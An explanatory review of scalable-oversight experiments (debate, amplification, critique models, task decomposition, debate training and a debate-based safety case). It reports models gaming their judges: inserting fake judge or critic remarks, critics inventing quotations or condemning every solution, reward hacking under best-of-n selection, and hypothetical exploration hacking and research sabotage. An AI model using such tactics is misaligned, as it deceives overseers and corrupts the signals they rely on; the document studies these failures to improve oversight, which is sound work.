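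The experiments on code and logic puzzles therefore show how debate works with an AI supervisor, and people might respond differently to the same arguments. The distinction also matters for training, because training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. Kenton and colleagues found that a model trained directly on an AI judge's verdicts learned to exploit that judge's weaknesses, which people may not share. Researchers could check for such differences by showing people a sample of the same debates, as Rahman and colleagues did.

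## On which tasks have recursive reward modelling, amplification and critique been tested?

Researchers have tested these protocols much less than debate, mostly on small algorithmic problems, summaries and computer programs. Most experiments stop after one level of assistance, in which a model helps a person check some work and the researchers measure whether the person does better. Recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification are meant to go further, using the improved judgments to train a better assistant for the next task. The experiments on algorithmic problems and whole books come closest to doing this.

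### Algorithmic problems

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five problems with exact answers, such as finding the shortest route through a network. A short program did the job that amplification gives to a person, splitting each question into parts for copies of the model to answer.

One of the problems is about repeated shuffling. A permutation σ is a fixed rule that moves whatever is in position x to position σ(x), here with 64 positions. The question is where something ends up after k shuffles, written σ^k(x), for k up to 63. H never sees the whole rule, but it can look up where a single shuffle sends a single position. It splits each question roughly in half:

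σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

Suppose the question is where the card in position 5 ends up after 13 shuffles. H asks X where six shuffles move a card in position 5, and X answers 20. H then asks where six shuffles move a card in position 20, and X answers 41. Finally, H looks up where one more shuffle moves a card in position 41.

At first H can handle only two or three shuffles, by looking up each one. Once X has learned those answers, the two together can handle four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63.

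Each level is slightly less accurate than the one below. If X is right 99% of the time about six shuffles, the team will be right about 98% of the time about thirteen, because it needs two correct answers. Even so, X learned all five problems almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers. This bears on whether small mistakes by one agent grow larger in the next, which Leike and colleagues left open. But mistakes had little chance to grow here, because H always split the questions correctly and training moved on to larger problems only when X could predict at least 85% of the team's answers.

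Amplification needed far fewer examples from H than ordinary training needed correct answers. For the shuffling problem, H had to demonstrate its method about 7,000 times, while the model trained on true answers needed tens of millions of examples. That saving would matter a great deal if H were a person. However, a rule for splitting a shuffling problem is easy to write down, and Christiano and colleagues say their results do not show whether people can split up real problems.

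### Book summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, moved to a task without exact answers. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, with an average length of more than 100,000 words. Reading one book took a person over 12 hours, and writing a summary took another hour, so it would have been very expensive to collect thousands of human judgments about whole books. They divided the work into a tree instead:

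1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of a few hundred words each, and the model summarises every passage.
2. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarises the result.
3. The process repeats until one summary is left, usually after three rounds of summarising summaries.

People supervised the model by writing summaries or choosing the better of two. At the lowest level, they read the original passage. At higher levels, they read only the summaries from the level below and summaries of earlier parts of the book. Each task took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a whole book. Wu and colleagues describe the method as a form of both amplification and recursive reward modelling, because the lower-level summaries help people evaluate the higher-level ones.

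*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* tested its models on 40 popular books published in 2020, which the models had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but its average was well below that of the human summaries. Its highest-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* covers his health-care law, an oil spill and the raid on Osama bin Laden, but leaves out his childhood, his marriage and the election campaign, all of which the best human summary includes.

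Ratings for whole books were lower than those for any single level of the tree, because mistakes accumulated from one level to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues had told people to judge each summary only against the text it was made from. At the next level, that text would include the mistaken summary but not the scene, so a summary that repeated the proposal would have counted as accurate.

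Dividing every book in the same mechanical way also loses information. A detail in the third chapter of a mystery may become important only in the last chapter, after the summary of chapter three has dropped it. A growing resentment between two characters may appear in dozens of small remarks, none important enough to include in a chapter summary. A report on quantitative easing could define inflation one way in chapter two and another way in chapter nine, and accurate summaries of both chapters could still miss the inconsistency. A person who could choose the subquestions might ask about such things, but would first have to suspect that they were there.

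Extra training at the higher levels did not help. A model trained only on the opening section of each book, and on the summary that combined its passages, did about as well as one trained on whole trees. The last model trained on whole trees did worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why. One possible reason is that people agreed less about which summary was better when the summaries they had to read were less coherent. Recursive reward modelling could fail in the same way, because poor assistants would make a person's judgments less reliable, and those judgments would train the next agent.

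The experiment shows that this kind of supervision is practical and can train a fairly useful model. It doesn't show how accurate the supervision was, because Wu and colleagues did not compare judgments people made from summaries with judgments by people who had read the same chapters.

### Arguments split among several people

Amplification assumes that people can solve a hard problem by solving small pieces of it separately. The research organisation Ought called this factored cognition and tested it with people instead of models. In one experiment, Ought (2020) asked whether people could evaluate an argument if each of them saw only one step.

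The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then supported the claim with several subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Some judges saw the claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim and its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

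Ought also tested simpler versions, in which judges saw the main claim alone or the main claim with quotations.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Splitting the argument into steps seems to have helped a little, but the evidence is weak. Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, and chose different rules for each row. With three other sets of rules, accuracy was 67%, 59% and 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, which is a serious problem when rejecting one step means rejecting the whole argument. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will accept a sound four-step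 argument only 66% of the time.

Many of the mistakes occurred because no single judge had the necessary information. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers. The full review showed that they were adults, but only through scattered remarks, such as a mention that one had graduated from college. The second expert could reply only with short quotations, and none was enough by itself. Ought suggested letting the second expert explain an objection in their own words, which would bring the method closer to debate.

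Judges also missed gaps between steps. One expert claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and the judges didn't notice that nothing connected the excitement to the politics.

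Programming puzzles may be easier to divide than the task of judging a film reviewer's attitude, which has no parts that people can work on separately. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists an experiment called relay programming, in which people collaborate on mathematical puzzles that require code. In a discussion of one such experiment, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a participant recalled that some problems about prime numbers needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. Someone could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

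### Critiques of summaries

Critique requires less of the person, who sees the whole answer and a model's list of its possible flaws. It is also the first step of recursive reward modelling, where the critic acts as the person's assistant.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested critique on summaries of one aspect of a text. For example, a model described the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game.

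People looked for as many flaws as they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight critiques from a model. Those with critiques reported about 50% more flaws. To check whether they were simply believing the model, the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of readers' criticisms valid when readers had critiques and 73% when they didn't, so the critiques did not make readers noticeably more gullible.

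This is good evidence that critiques can help, though the task was fairly easy. People needed at most about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, and they could read the original text. The researchers also didn't use the improved evaluations to train a better summariser. They suggested this as a next step, followed by training "critiquers of critiquers", which would begin the recursion.

A critic can help only with the flaws it states. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their models could recognise bad answers without being able to explain what was wrong. A model wrote two summaries, and the researchers compared two ways of choosing the better one. The first used the model's estimate of whether each summary contained a flaw. In the second, a person read the model's critiques and decided which identified the more serious flaw. If the first method chooses better summaries, the model has information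 about their quality that its critiques do not convey.

The first method chose better summaries, and its advantage was about the same for small and large models. The same was true of a logic problem in which the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. But the written critiques worked better for addition and reading-comprehension questions.

The models may have detected particular flaws and failed to mention them, but a model might also recognise the writing style of someone whose summaries tend to be poor, without detecting any flaw in the summary at hand. The critic would then have nothing useful to tell the judge. Saunders and colleagues also trained their critics only to imitate human critiques, and rewarding helpful critiques might bring out more of what a model can detect.

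### Critiques of code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did train a critic, CriticGPT, with such rewards. It takes a request and the program a chatbot wrote in response, and comments on particular lines. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether a file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a different folder whose name started the same way would also pass the check.

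To collect training data, the researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into working code and describe each one. The programmers then compared several critiques of the altered code. They knew about at least one real bug, so they could tell whether a critique had found it. Without these planted bugs, people agreed less about which critique was better, and the critics trained on their judgments performed much worse.

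CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. People comparing the reviews preferred CriticGPT's more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs, and 63% of the time for bugs that occurred naturally in a chatbot's code. The natural bugs were easier for people to catch, partly because someone had already found them.

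However, CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. A critic that makes more claims finds more real bugs but also reports more false ones. The researchers could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would produce the best training data.

When human reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some and occasionally added their own. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than reviews by people working alone. The reviewers mainly helped by filtering out false criticisms, which a debate judge also has to do, but without being able to rewrite the critic's speech.

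The researchers also ran a critic on answers that had been rated "flawless" during ChatGPT's training, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, people agreed 24% of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated flawless answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating. The comparison exaggerates the critic's effect on people's judgment, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. But it does show that a critic can direct people to the answers most worth checking again.

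McAleese and colleagues did not train a programming model on the assisted reviews, so they had to assume that catching more bugs would lead to better programs. They note that this assumption could fail if the critic introduces a consistent bias. The programs they tested were also short, and they did not study bugs spread across many lines, which are harder to point to and explain.

Market making would train a critic by rewarding it for moving a person away from a predicted verdict. McAleese and colleagues list it among the methods proposed in theory. The experiments they cite as later progress tested debate and people working with a chatbot, not market making.

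### Dividing up programs for people to repair

A model can also rearrange an answer so that a person can check it more easily. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to divide faulty programs into smaller functions, each with a description of what it should do. The new version had to give the same outputs as the original on the test cases, so the division didn't fix the program. A person then tried to repair the new version.

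Wu and colleagues had divided every book by the same rule. Wen and colleagues instead looked for divisions that helped people in practice. They measured each one by its assistive value:

η(A) = ∫₀ᵀ eval(Aₜ) dt

Here Aₜ is the program after a person has worked on it for time t, eval is the share of tests it passes, and T is the time limit. The score is the area under a graph of the share of tests passed over time. With a limit of 60 minutes, someone whose program passes no tests until minute 10, and 80% of them from then on, scores 40. Someone whose program passes no tests until minute 40, and 80% from then on, scores 16.

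The researchers collected these scores and asked programmers what had helped or hindered them. They gave GPT-4 the resulting examples and had it criticise and revise a proposed division, then choose the most promising version. In one program, GPT-4 put two special cases into separate functions, and the people repairing it quickly noticed that a third was missing.

Thirty programmers took part in the study, working for 177 hours in total. Eleven were experts, and six of those had won medals in national or international competitions.

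| Programmers | Programs fully repaired, original version | Programs fully repaired, divided version |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

With help, the non-experts slightly outperformed the experts without it. They also reached a given level of accuracy in 12 minutes instead of 40. The benefit was largest on hard problems and very small on easy ones. A simpler method that put every loop and condition into its own function helped less, so dividing a program into smaller pieces is not enough by itself.

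When people were shown two divisions and asked which would help more, they picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-3.5-Turbo picked it 62.5% of the time after seeing examples of earlier repairs. This may be a problem for amplification, which relies on a person to choose good subquestions. It might help to have a model learn from how people actually perform instead of from what they think will help them.

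Every program in the human test was faulty, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would help someone decide whether to accept a program. Wen and colleagues tested that only with GPT-4 judging its own programs. With the method, its accuracy rose from 10.2% to 42.9% on one set of problems and from 26.7% to 62.5% on another. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so GPT-4 remained a poor judge of the first set.

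### A word game with a deliberately flawed judge

In all these experiments, the judge's weaknesses were those the participants already had. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which the researchers chose the judge's weaknesses and rewarded the model for exploiting them. They used a simplified version of the party game Codenames. The model gives a one-word clue, and an automatic guesser picks words from a list in order of their similarity to the clue. The model scores a point for every good word the guesser picks before its first bad one.

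Suppose the clue is "water", and the guesser would pick "river", "boat" and then the bad word "bank". The true score is 2, but a judge that doesn't check "bank" will give a higher score. The judges in this experiment were short computer programs with flaws like this. A negligent judge ignored two of the four bad words, and a biased judge checked all four but greatly underestimated how similar two of them were to the clue.

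The researchers compared three ways of training the model. In the simplest, the judge estimated the score without help. In a form of open consultancy, the model also listed the good words it expected the guesser to pick, and the judge decided whether the list was right. In critique, a second model could object that the guesser would pick a particular bad word before one on the list, and the judge checked the objection. In half of the comparison, the model earned an extra reward for misleading the judge. The table shows the model's average true score.

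| Judge and protocol | No reward for misleading | Reward for misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without flaws, alone | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Negligent, alone | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Negligent, open consultancy | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| Negligent, critique | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Biased, alone | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Biased, open consultancy | 2.76 | 2.38 |
| Biased, critique | 2.60 | 2.40 |

Critique almost completely protected the negligent judge, because the critic searched for the bad words when the judge neglected to. The researchers point out that their code guaranteed this result. A judge who checks every objection correctly doesn't need to search for bad words. Critique could not correct the biased judge, who misjudged valid objections even after reading them. People's mistaken beliefs about a topic may cause the same problem.

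The protocols are probably less useful against bias than the last two rows suggest. The researchers replaced the model with a search program that chose the best of eight random clues. Rewarding this program for misleading the biased judge reduced the true score to about 1.1 or 1.2 under all three protocols. The trained model may not have learned to exploit the judge as thoroughly.

Rewarding a model for misleading the judge is useful beyond this game because it can reveal how much damage a judge's flaw allows. Without that reward, the negligent judge seemed only slightly worse than the flawless one, so a test could easily have missed the extent of the damage. The method requires a flawless judge for comparison, which is simple to write for a word game but may not exist for a legal proposal or an economic report.

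### Agents that grade their own subtasks

Recent AI agents often divide a task among copies of themselves, which resembles amplification. Training them raises a similar problem, because the subtasks they create have no answer key, even if a program can check the final result.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to grade these subtasks itself. Before handing over a subtask, the model writes a rubric of weighted criteria for success. One copy of the model then carries out the subtask, and another scores the work against the rubric. Writing the rubric first prevents the model from adjusting the criteria to fit the work it gets back.

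The model could still learn to write rubrics that are easy to satisfy. To prevent this, the researchers had it attempt the same subtask several times and used an outside check to label each attempt a success or failure. The model earned more reward for a rubric that scored the successes above the failures. The researchers tested the method on two text games, one about crafting items from recipes and one about coordinating several agents in a shared world.

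| How the model's subtasks were graded in training | Crafting | Shared world |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check of every subtask | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Model's own rubrics, without rubric training | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Model's own rubrics, with rubric training | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, plus a reward for useful delegation | 74.3% | 65.1% |

The percentages are the share of whole tasks completed. Most of the improvement in the shared world came after the model learned to write better rubrics. The full method also made fewer calls to an external AI judge during training there, about 36,000 instead of 148,000. But it still needed a sound outside check. When the researchers also rewarded rubrics for spreading the scores further apart, whether or not the higher scores went to better work, success on the crafting game fell from 74.8% to 65.8%.

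This differs from recursive reward modelling, in which assistants help a person apply the person's own standards to work that is too hard to judge alone. In Lyu and colleagues' method, a program rather than a person decides whether the whole task has succeeded, and self-grading helps the model learn to reach that result. They measured how many tasks the agent completed, not whether a weaker supervisor could tell good work from bad.

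The grader is also likely to miss the worker's errors because both are the same model. If a statistical method is unsuitable for a report on quantitative easing and the model doesn't detect this, it may use the method and then give the analysis full marks. A human supervisor with an AI assistant may miss the error too, but can consult an economist. In the games, checking whether the crafted item existed at the end could expose such errors.

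## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

Most experiments so far have prompted existing models to debate. Training can turn a rare mistake by the judge into the model's usual way of winning. In 2026, two teams trained models to debate, and a third imitated training by selecting the best of many outputs. Having a critic generally led to better solutions, but in both training experiments the critics also learned to mislead the judge.

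### How optimisation exposes a judge's mistakes

Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions to a hard problem and a judge scores each from 0 to 1. The 100 correct solutions score 0.8, and 890 wrong ones score 0.3. The other 10 are also wrong, but they score 0.95 because they use a trick, such as citing a theorem that doesn't exist. If the judge accepts everything above 0.5, it classifies 99% of the solutions correctly.

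Now suppose someone draws n solutions at random and keeps the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-n selection.

| Solutions drawn | Average score of the one kept | Chance that it is correct | Chance that it uses the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.66 | 59% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.78 | 72% | 18% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 37% | 63% |

Choosing the solution the judge scores highest helps at first, because correct solutions outscore ordinary wrong ones. With enough samples, the chosen solution is usually a wrong one that tricks the judge. The judge's score rises throughout, so someone who sees only the scores can't tell when accuracy starts to fall. Training has a similar effect and can go further, because it makes the model produce these deceptive solutions more often.

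A critic could help by exposing the trick. But the critic's reward depends on the same judge, so the critic may learn its own tricks for getting correct solutions rejected.

In earlier experiments where the story was hidden from the judge, both Khan and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning. Michael took this as evidence that further optimisation would go well. But the experimenters assigned the answers those debaters defended, so the results don't show whether training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

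Researchers disagree about whether RLHF already teaches models to mislead human judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reported that it does on reading comprehension and programming tasks. A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argues that bugs in the experiment are serious enough to threaten this conclusion, but gives only partial evidence that fixing them would change it.

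### Three experiments

Kenton and colleagues used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Another team used MATH, an easier collection of competition problems. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, left its models unchanged and applied best-of-n selection to programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F, which the model had to prove in the proof-checking language Lean.

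| | AIME-like problems | MATH | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Qwen3-30B | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B | Mainly Qwen3.6-35B |
| Optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n selection |
| Effect of a critic on solutions | Higher accuracy, which lasted | Higher accuracy with the weaker judge | Generally higher accuracy |
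| Effect of optimising the critic | Misleading tactics, but fairly stable verdicts | Judge rejected more correct solutions | No measurable difference |

In each experiment, the judge could read the whole problem and solution, and the critic did better when the judge rejected the solution. Elasky and colleagues' critic, by contrast, could agree with the proposer and share the win.

### Competition mathematics

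Kenton and colleagues compared three sources of reward. In the baseline, the judge read only the proposer's solution. In debate, it also read a short critique. The third source was the true answers, which served as an approximate upper limit. The judge model could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The debater started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on problems kept out of training |
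|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

The share of the gap that debate recovered is:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This figure is imprecise because the gap is small. The upper limit comes from a single training run. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if that run had scored one point higher, and 57% if it had scored one point lower. Kenton and colleagues also note that their statistics understate the uncertainty because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

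The difference after the peak matters more. In the baseline, accuracy fell while the judge's scores kept rising, so a developer without an answer key could easily train past the best point. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak.

The baseline's most common trick was to insert remarks that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile while a boss adds nine letters during the day. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The model answered 128, which would be correct if letter 9 always arrived after lunch and was typed first. But the secretary might type letter 9 before lunch or partway through the afternoon, so the correct answer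 is 704. The judge accepted the model's solution, which included the comment "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws", although the baseline had no critic called Bob.

As training continued, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A critic gave the judge something specific to check. In one debate, the proposer had to minimise an expression. It worked out that a certain sum was at least about 3.62, then assumed the sum could equal that value. The critic pointed out that no suitable numbers would produce it, and the judge checked the algebra and rejected the solution.

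Tricks also seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on true answers did much worse on new problems than it had with the full set, while the model trained by the judge lost less of its ability to earn reward. They suggest one trick may fool the judge on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical method works only on some. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool might therefore be enough for the model to learn a general habit of using tricks.

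### Limits on the critic

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues penalised critiques over a set length, which was 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. The critic could still reason privately at any length. In early trials without a limit, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. They report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed.

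These limits may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. A critic with 100 words can say that a step is invalid, but may not have room to prove it to the judge. This would be a bigger problem for a hundred-page report on quantitative easing than for a one-page solution.

Instructions had little lasting effect on the critics. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Because the critic received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, it later stopped agreeing and behaved like a critic instructed to attack solutions. It looked for skipped steps and unjustified claims, but also objected to harmless ambiguities, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers.

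In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline exploited this judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further, almost to the level of debate with the stronger judge. Replies had made no difference with the stronger judge, and tests with prompted models had found little benefit from rebuttals. Rebuttals may therefore become more useful when the judge is weak and the critic has learned to exploit it.

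In the weak judge's debates, however, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer replied with accusations in capital letters. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading both sides.

Kenton and colleagues also trained critics on the true answers while keeping the proposer fixed. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions itself learned to do so reasonably well. A critic rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or tended not to change its verdict. The difficulty here seems to be partly with the judge, whereas Saunders and colleagues had found that critics can fail to mention flaws they have detected.

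Some simpler alternatives to debate failed. When the judge picked the better of two solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline. Asking for solutions in short numbered steps didn't help either.

The experiment also measured only final answers, and the judge had instructions to accept a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Even if the critic finds a real error in one step, the judge still has to work out whether the final answer is right, and may need to solve the problem independently. This removes much of the advantage of narrowing a debate to a single step.

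### When the critic attacks everything

The MATH experiment compared a single critique with a four-turn debate, in which the proposer replied and the critic spoke again. With the weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, both versions led to higher accuracy than training without a critic, but lower accuracy than training on true answers. With the stronger judge, all the methods produced similar results, probably because that judge could already identify almost every correct solution.

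The solutions improved, but the weaker judge's verdicts in the four-turn debate became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in emphatic language, for instance by saying it did not meet the standard of a complete proof. It had also learned to agree with the proposer in its first turn and attack in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The same trend appeared more gradually with the stronger judge.

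The proposer could improve while the judge got worse because training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above average. Suppose an overly harsh judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A correct solution still receives four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so the proposer still learns to solve problems. Arcadia Alignment notes that the judge's verdicts only need to be consistently informative on average. If the critic could get every solution rejected, the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

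This experiment is weaker evidence than Kenton and colleagues'. The published comparison used a single random seed, and the researchers spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the debaters could solve most of the problems at the start. They think this is why the other team limited each model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which left more room for improvement but made the model artificially weak.

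The two experiments agree more than their headline results suggest, because critics in both learned to exploit the judge when the format allowed it. The tight word limit may explain why Kenton and colleagues' judge remained more reliable, although the models and problems also differed. The order of turns may matter too, since Kenton and colleagues' longer debates ended with the proposer's reply, while the four-turn debates on MATH ended with the critic. The MATH team suggests having both sides submit their final statements at the same time, or penalising the critic when the proposer shows that a criticism is unfounded.

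### Selecting the best of many outputs

Training is expensive and changes both debaters at once, so it is hard to tell whether an improvement comes from a better critic. Arcadia Alignment instead had a model write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge scored every combination by the probability it gave to "yes, this solution is correct". The researchers could then vary how strongly they selected for successful solutions and for successful critiques.

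A tree with three solutions and three critiques of each shows how this works. The numbers are invented.

| Solution | Score with no critique | Scores after each critique | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.70 | 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| B (wrong but persuasive) | 0.90 | 0.80, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| C (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Without a critic, a proposer selected for high scores would offer B. An ordinary critic picks a critique at random, so each solution's value is the average of its three scores, and the proposer would offer A. A fully optimised critic picks the critique that lowers the score most, so each solution's value is its lowest score. The proposer would still offer A, and A's lead over B would be wider.

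The real results were similar to the example with the trick. Without a critic, selecting more strongly for solutions the judge liked reduced accuracy on the programming problems. Adding a critic reversed this and helped with the Lean proofs. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but lowered it on the proofs. Optimising the critic made no measurable difference on any of the three tasks.

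The researchers also gave the proposer extra thinking time to match the length of a debate. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more than debate on the Lean proofs.

A follow-up analysis suggests that an ordinary critic was enough because much of the benefit came from averaging over many critiques, which reduces the influence of luck. In the example, a proposer that happened to face only the weakest critique of B would score 0.80, more than A could. Averaging over all three critiques corrects this, even with an unoptimised critic. Choosing the strongest critique added little beyond averaging, except possibly in programming debates with rebuttals.

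One programming problem shows how a stronger critique can help. The task was to calculate how many random steps, on average, it takes to visit every point on a tree with N branches of length M, starting from the centre. The proposer guessed a formula that fitted the example in the problem statement. For two branches of length 1, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6 as the correct value and found no error, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. When a stronger critique calculated 4 and declared the formula wrong, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

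The correct value is 5. It takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. The stronger critique was therefore right to reject the formula, but its evidence was wrong, and the judge did not catch the mistake. This critique would have given the proposer a useful training signal, but the judge might equally have accepted a similar mistake in a critique of a correct formula.

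This study has limited power to detect a benefit from better critics because it used 28 questions and the estimates become noisier as selection becomes stronger. The debaters also could not reason privately, so critics sometimes listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which probably made the judge less willing to believe the real one.

Best-of-n selection is also weaker than training, because it can choose only among outputs the model already produces. Kenton and colleagues report that early trials with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and conclude that the critic needs to train alongside the proposer. A fixed critic may work when the proposer picks the best of 20 solutions, but fail once the proposer has trained for thousands of rounds and learned what that critic misses. Neither team has tested this explanation directly.

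### Does it matter if the critic is dishonest?

Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic's honesty mostly doesn't matter, because after training they discard the critic and use only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case whatever the truth, and they would count a debate in which the critic lies as working correctly if the proposer's answers are right. In their experiment, the proposer stayed accurate even though many critiques were poor.

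This view is reasonable if the only aim is to train the proposer and someone can check that its answers are improving. The mathematics experiments had an answer key, which made this check possible. Without one, a developer would see only that the judge was rejecting more solutions, and could not tell whether the critic had become better at finding real flaws or at inventing them. Kenton and colleagues themselves say that the critic's tactics do not inspire confidence.

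Using one model as both proposer and critic also carries a risk. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards partly because a model rewarded for cheating on training tasks might become more willing to cheat in general. By the same reasoning, rewarding a model for inventing quotations as a critic might make it less honest as a proposer. They did not measure this. Training two separate models would keep the habit from passing directly from critic to proposer, but would require twice the memory.

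A dishonest critic also has fewer uses. A developer could not show its comments to people as a reliable guide to a model's mistakes, the way McAleese and colleagues did with CriticGPT, or use it as an assistant in recursive reward modelling.

Unfair criticism might also affect what the proposer learns on less clear-cut tasks. If a critic complained about every unqualified statement in a report on quantitative easing, and the judge usually agreed, the proposer might learn to hedge every sentence instead of improving its analysis. This would be easier to notice in mathematics, where the final answer is either right or wrong.

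### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what such an argument would look like for a model trained by debate. Their example is an AI agent that carries out research in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper. The main worry is that it might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The argument rests on four claims:

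1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could do much better by adopting a different policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small, known share of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit during use, because debate training continues on the system's new outputs.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

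Kenton and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence for the first claim. They matched proposers and critics from slightly different points in training and found that both seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training, without cycling. But this suggests only a local equilibrium, since the critic might have a much better strategy that never came up in training.

A model might even avoid such a strategy on purpose so that training does not reinforce it, which is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues would therefore require "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. One suggested test is to keep the proposer fixed and train the critic further. If the proposer's reward barely falls, this is evidence that it was not holding back.

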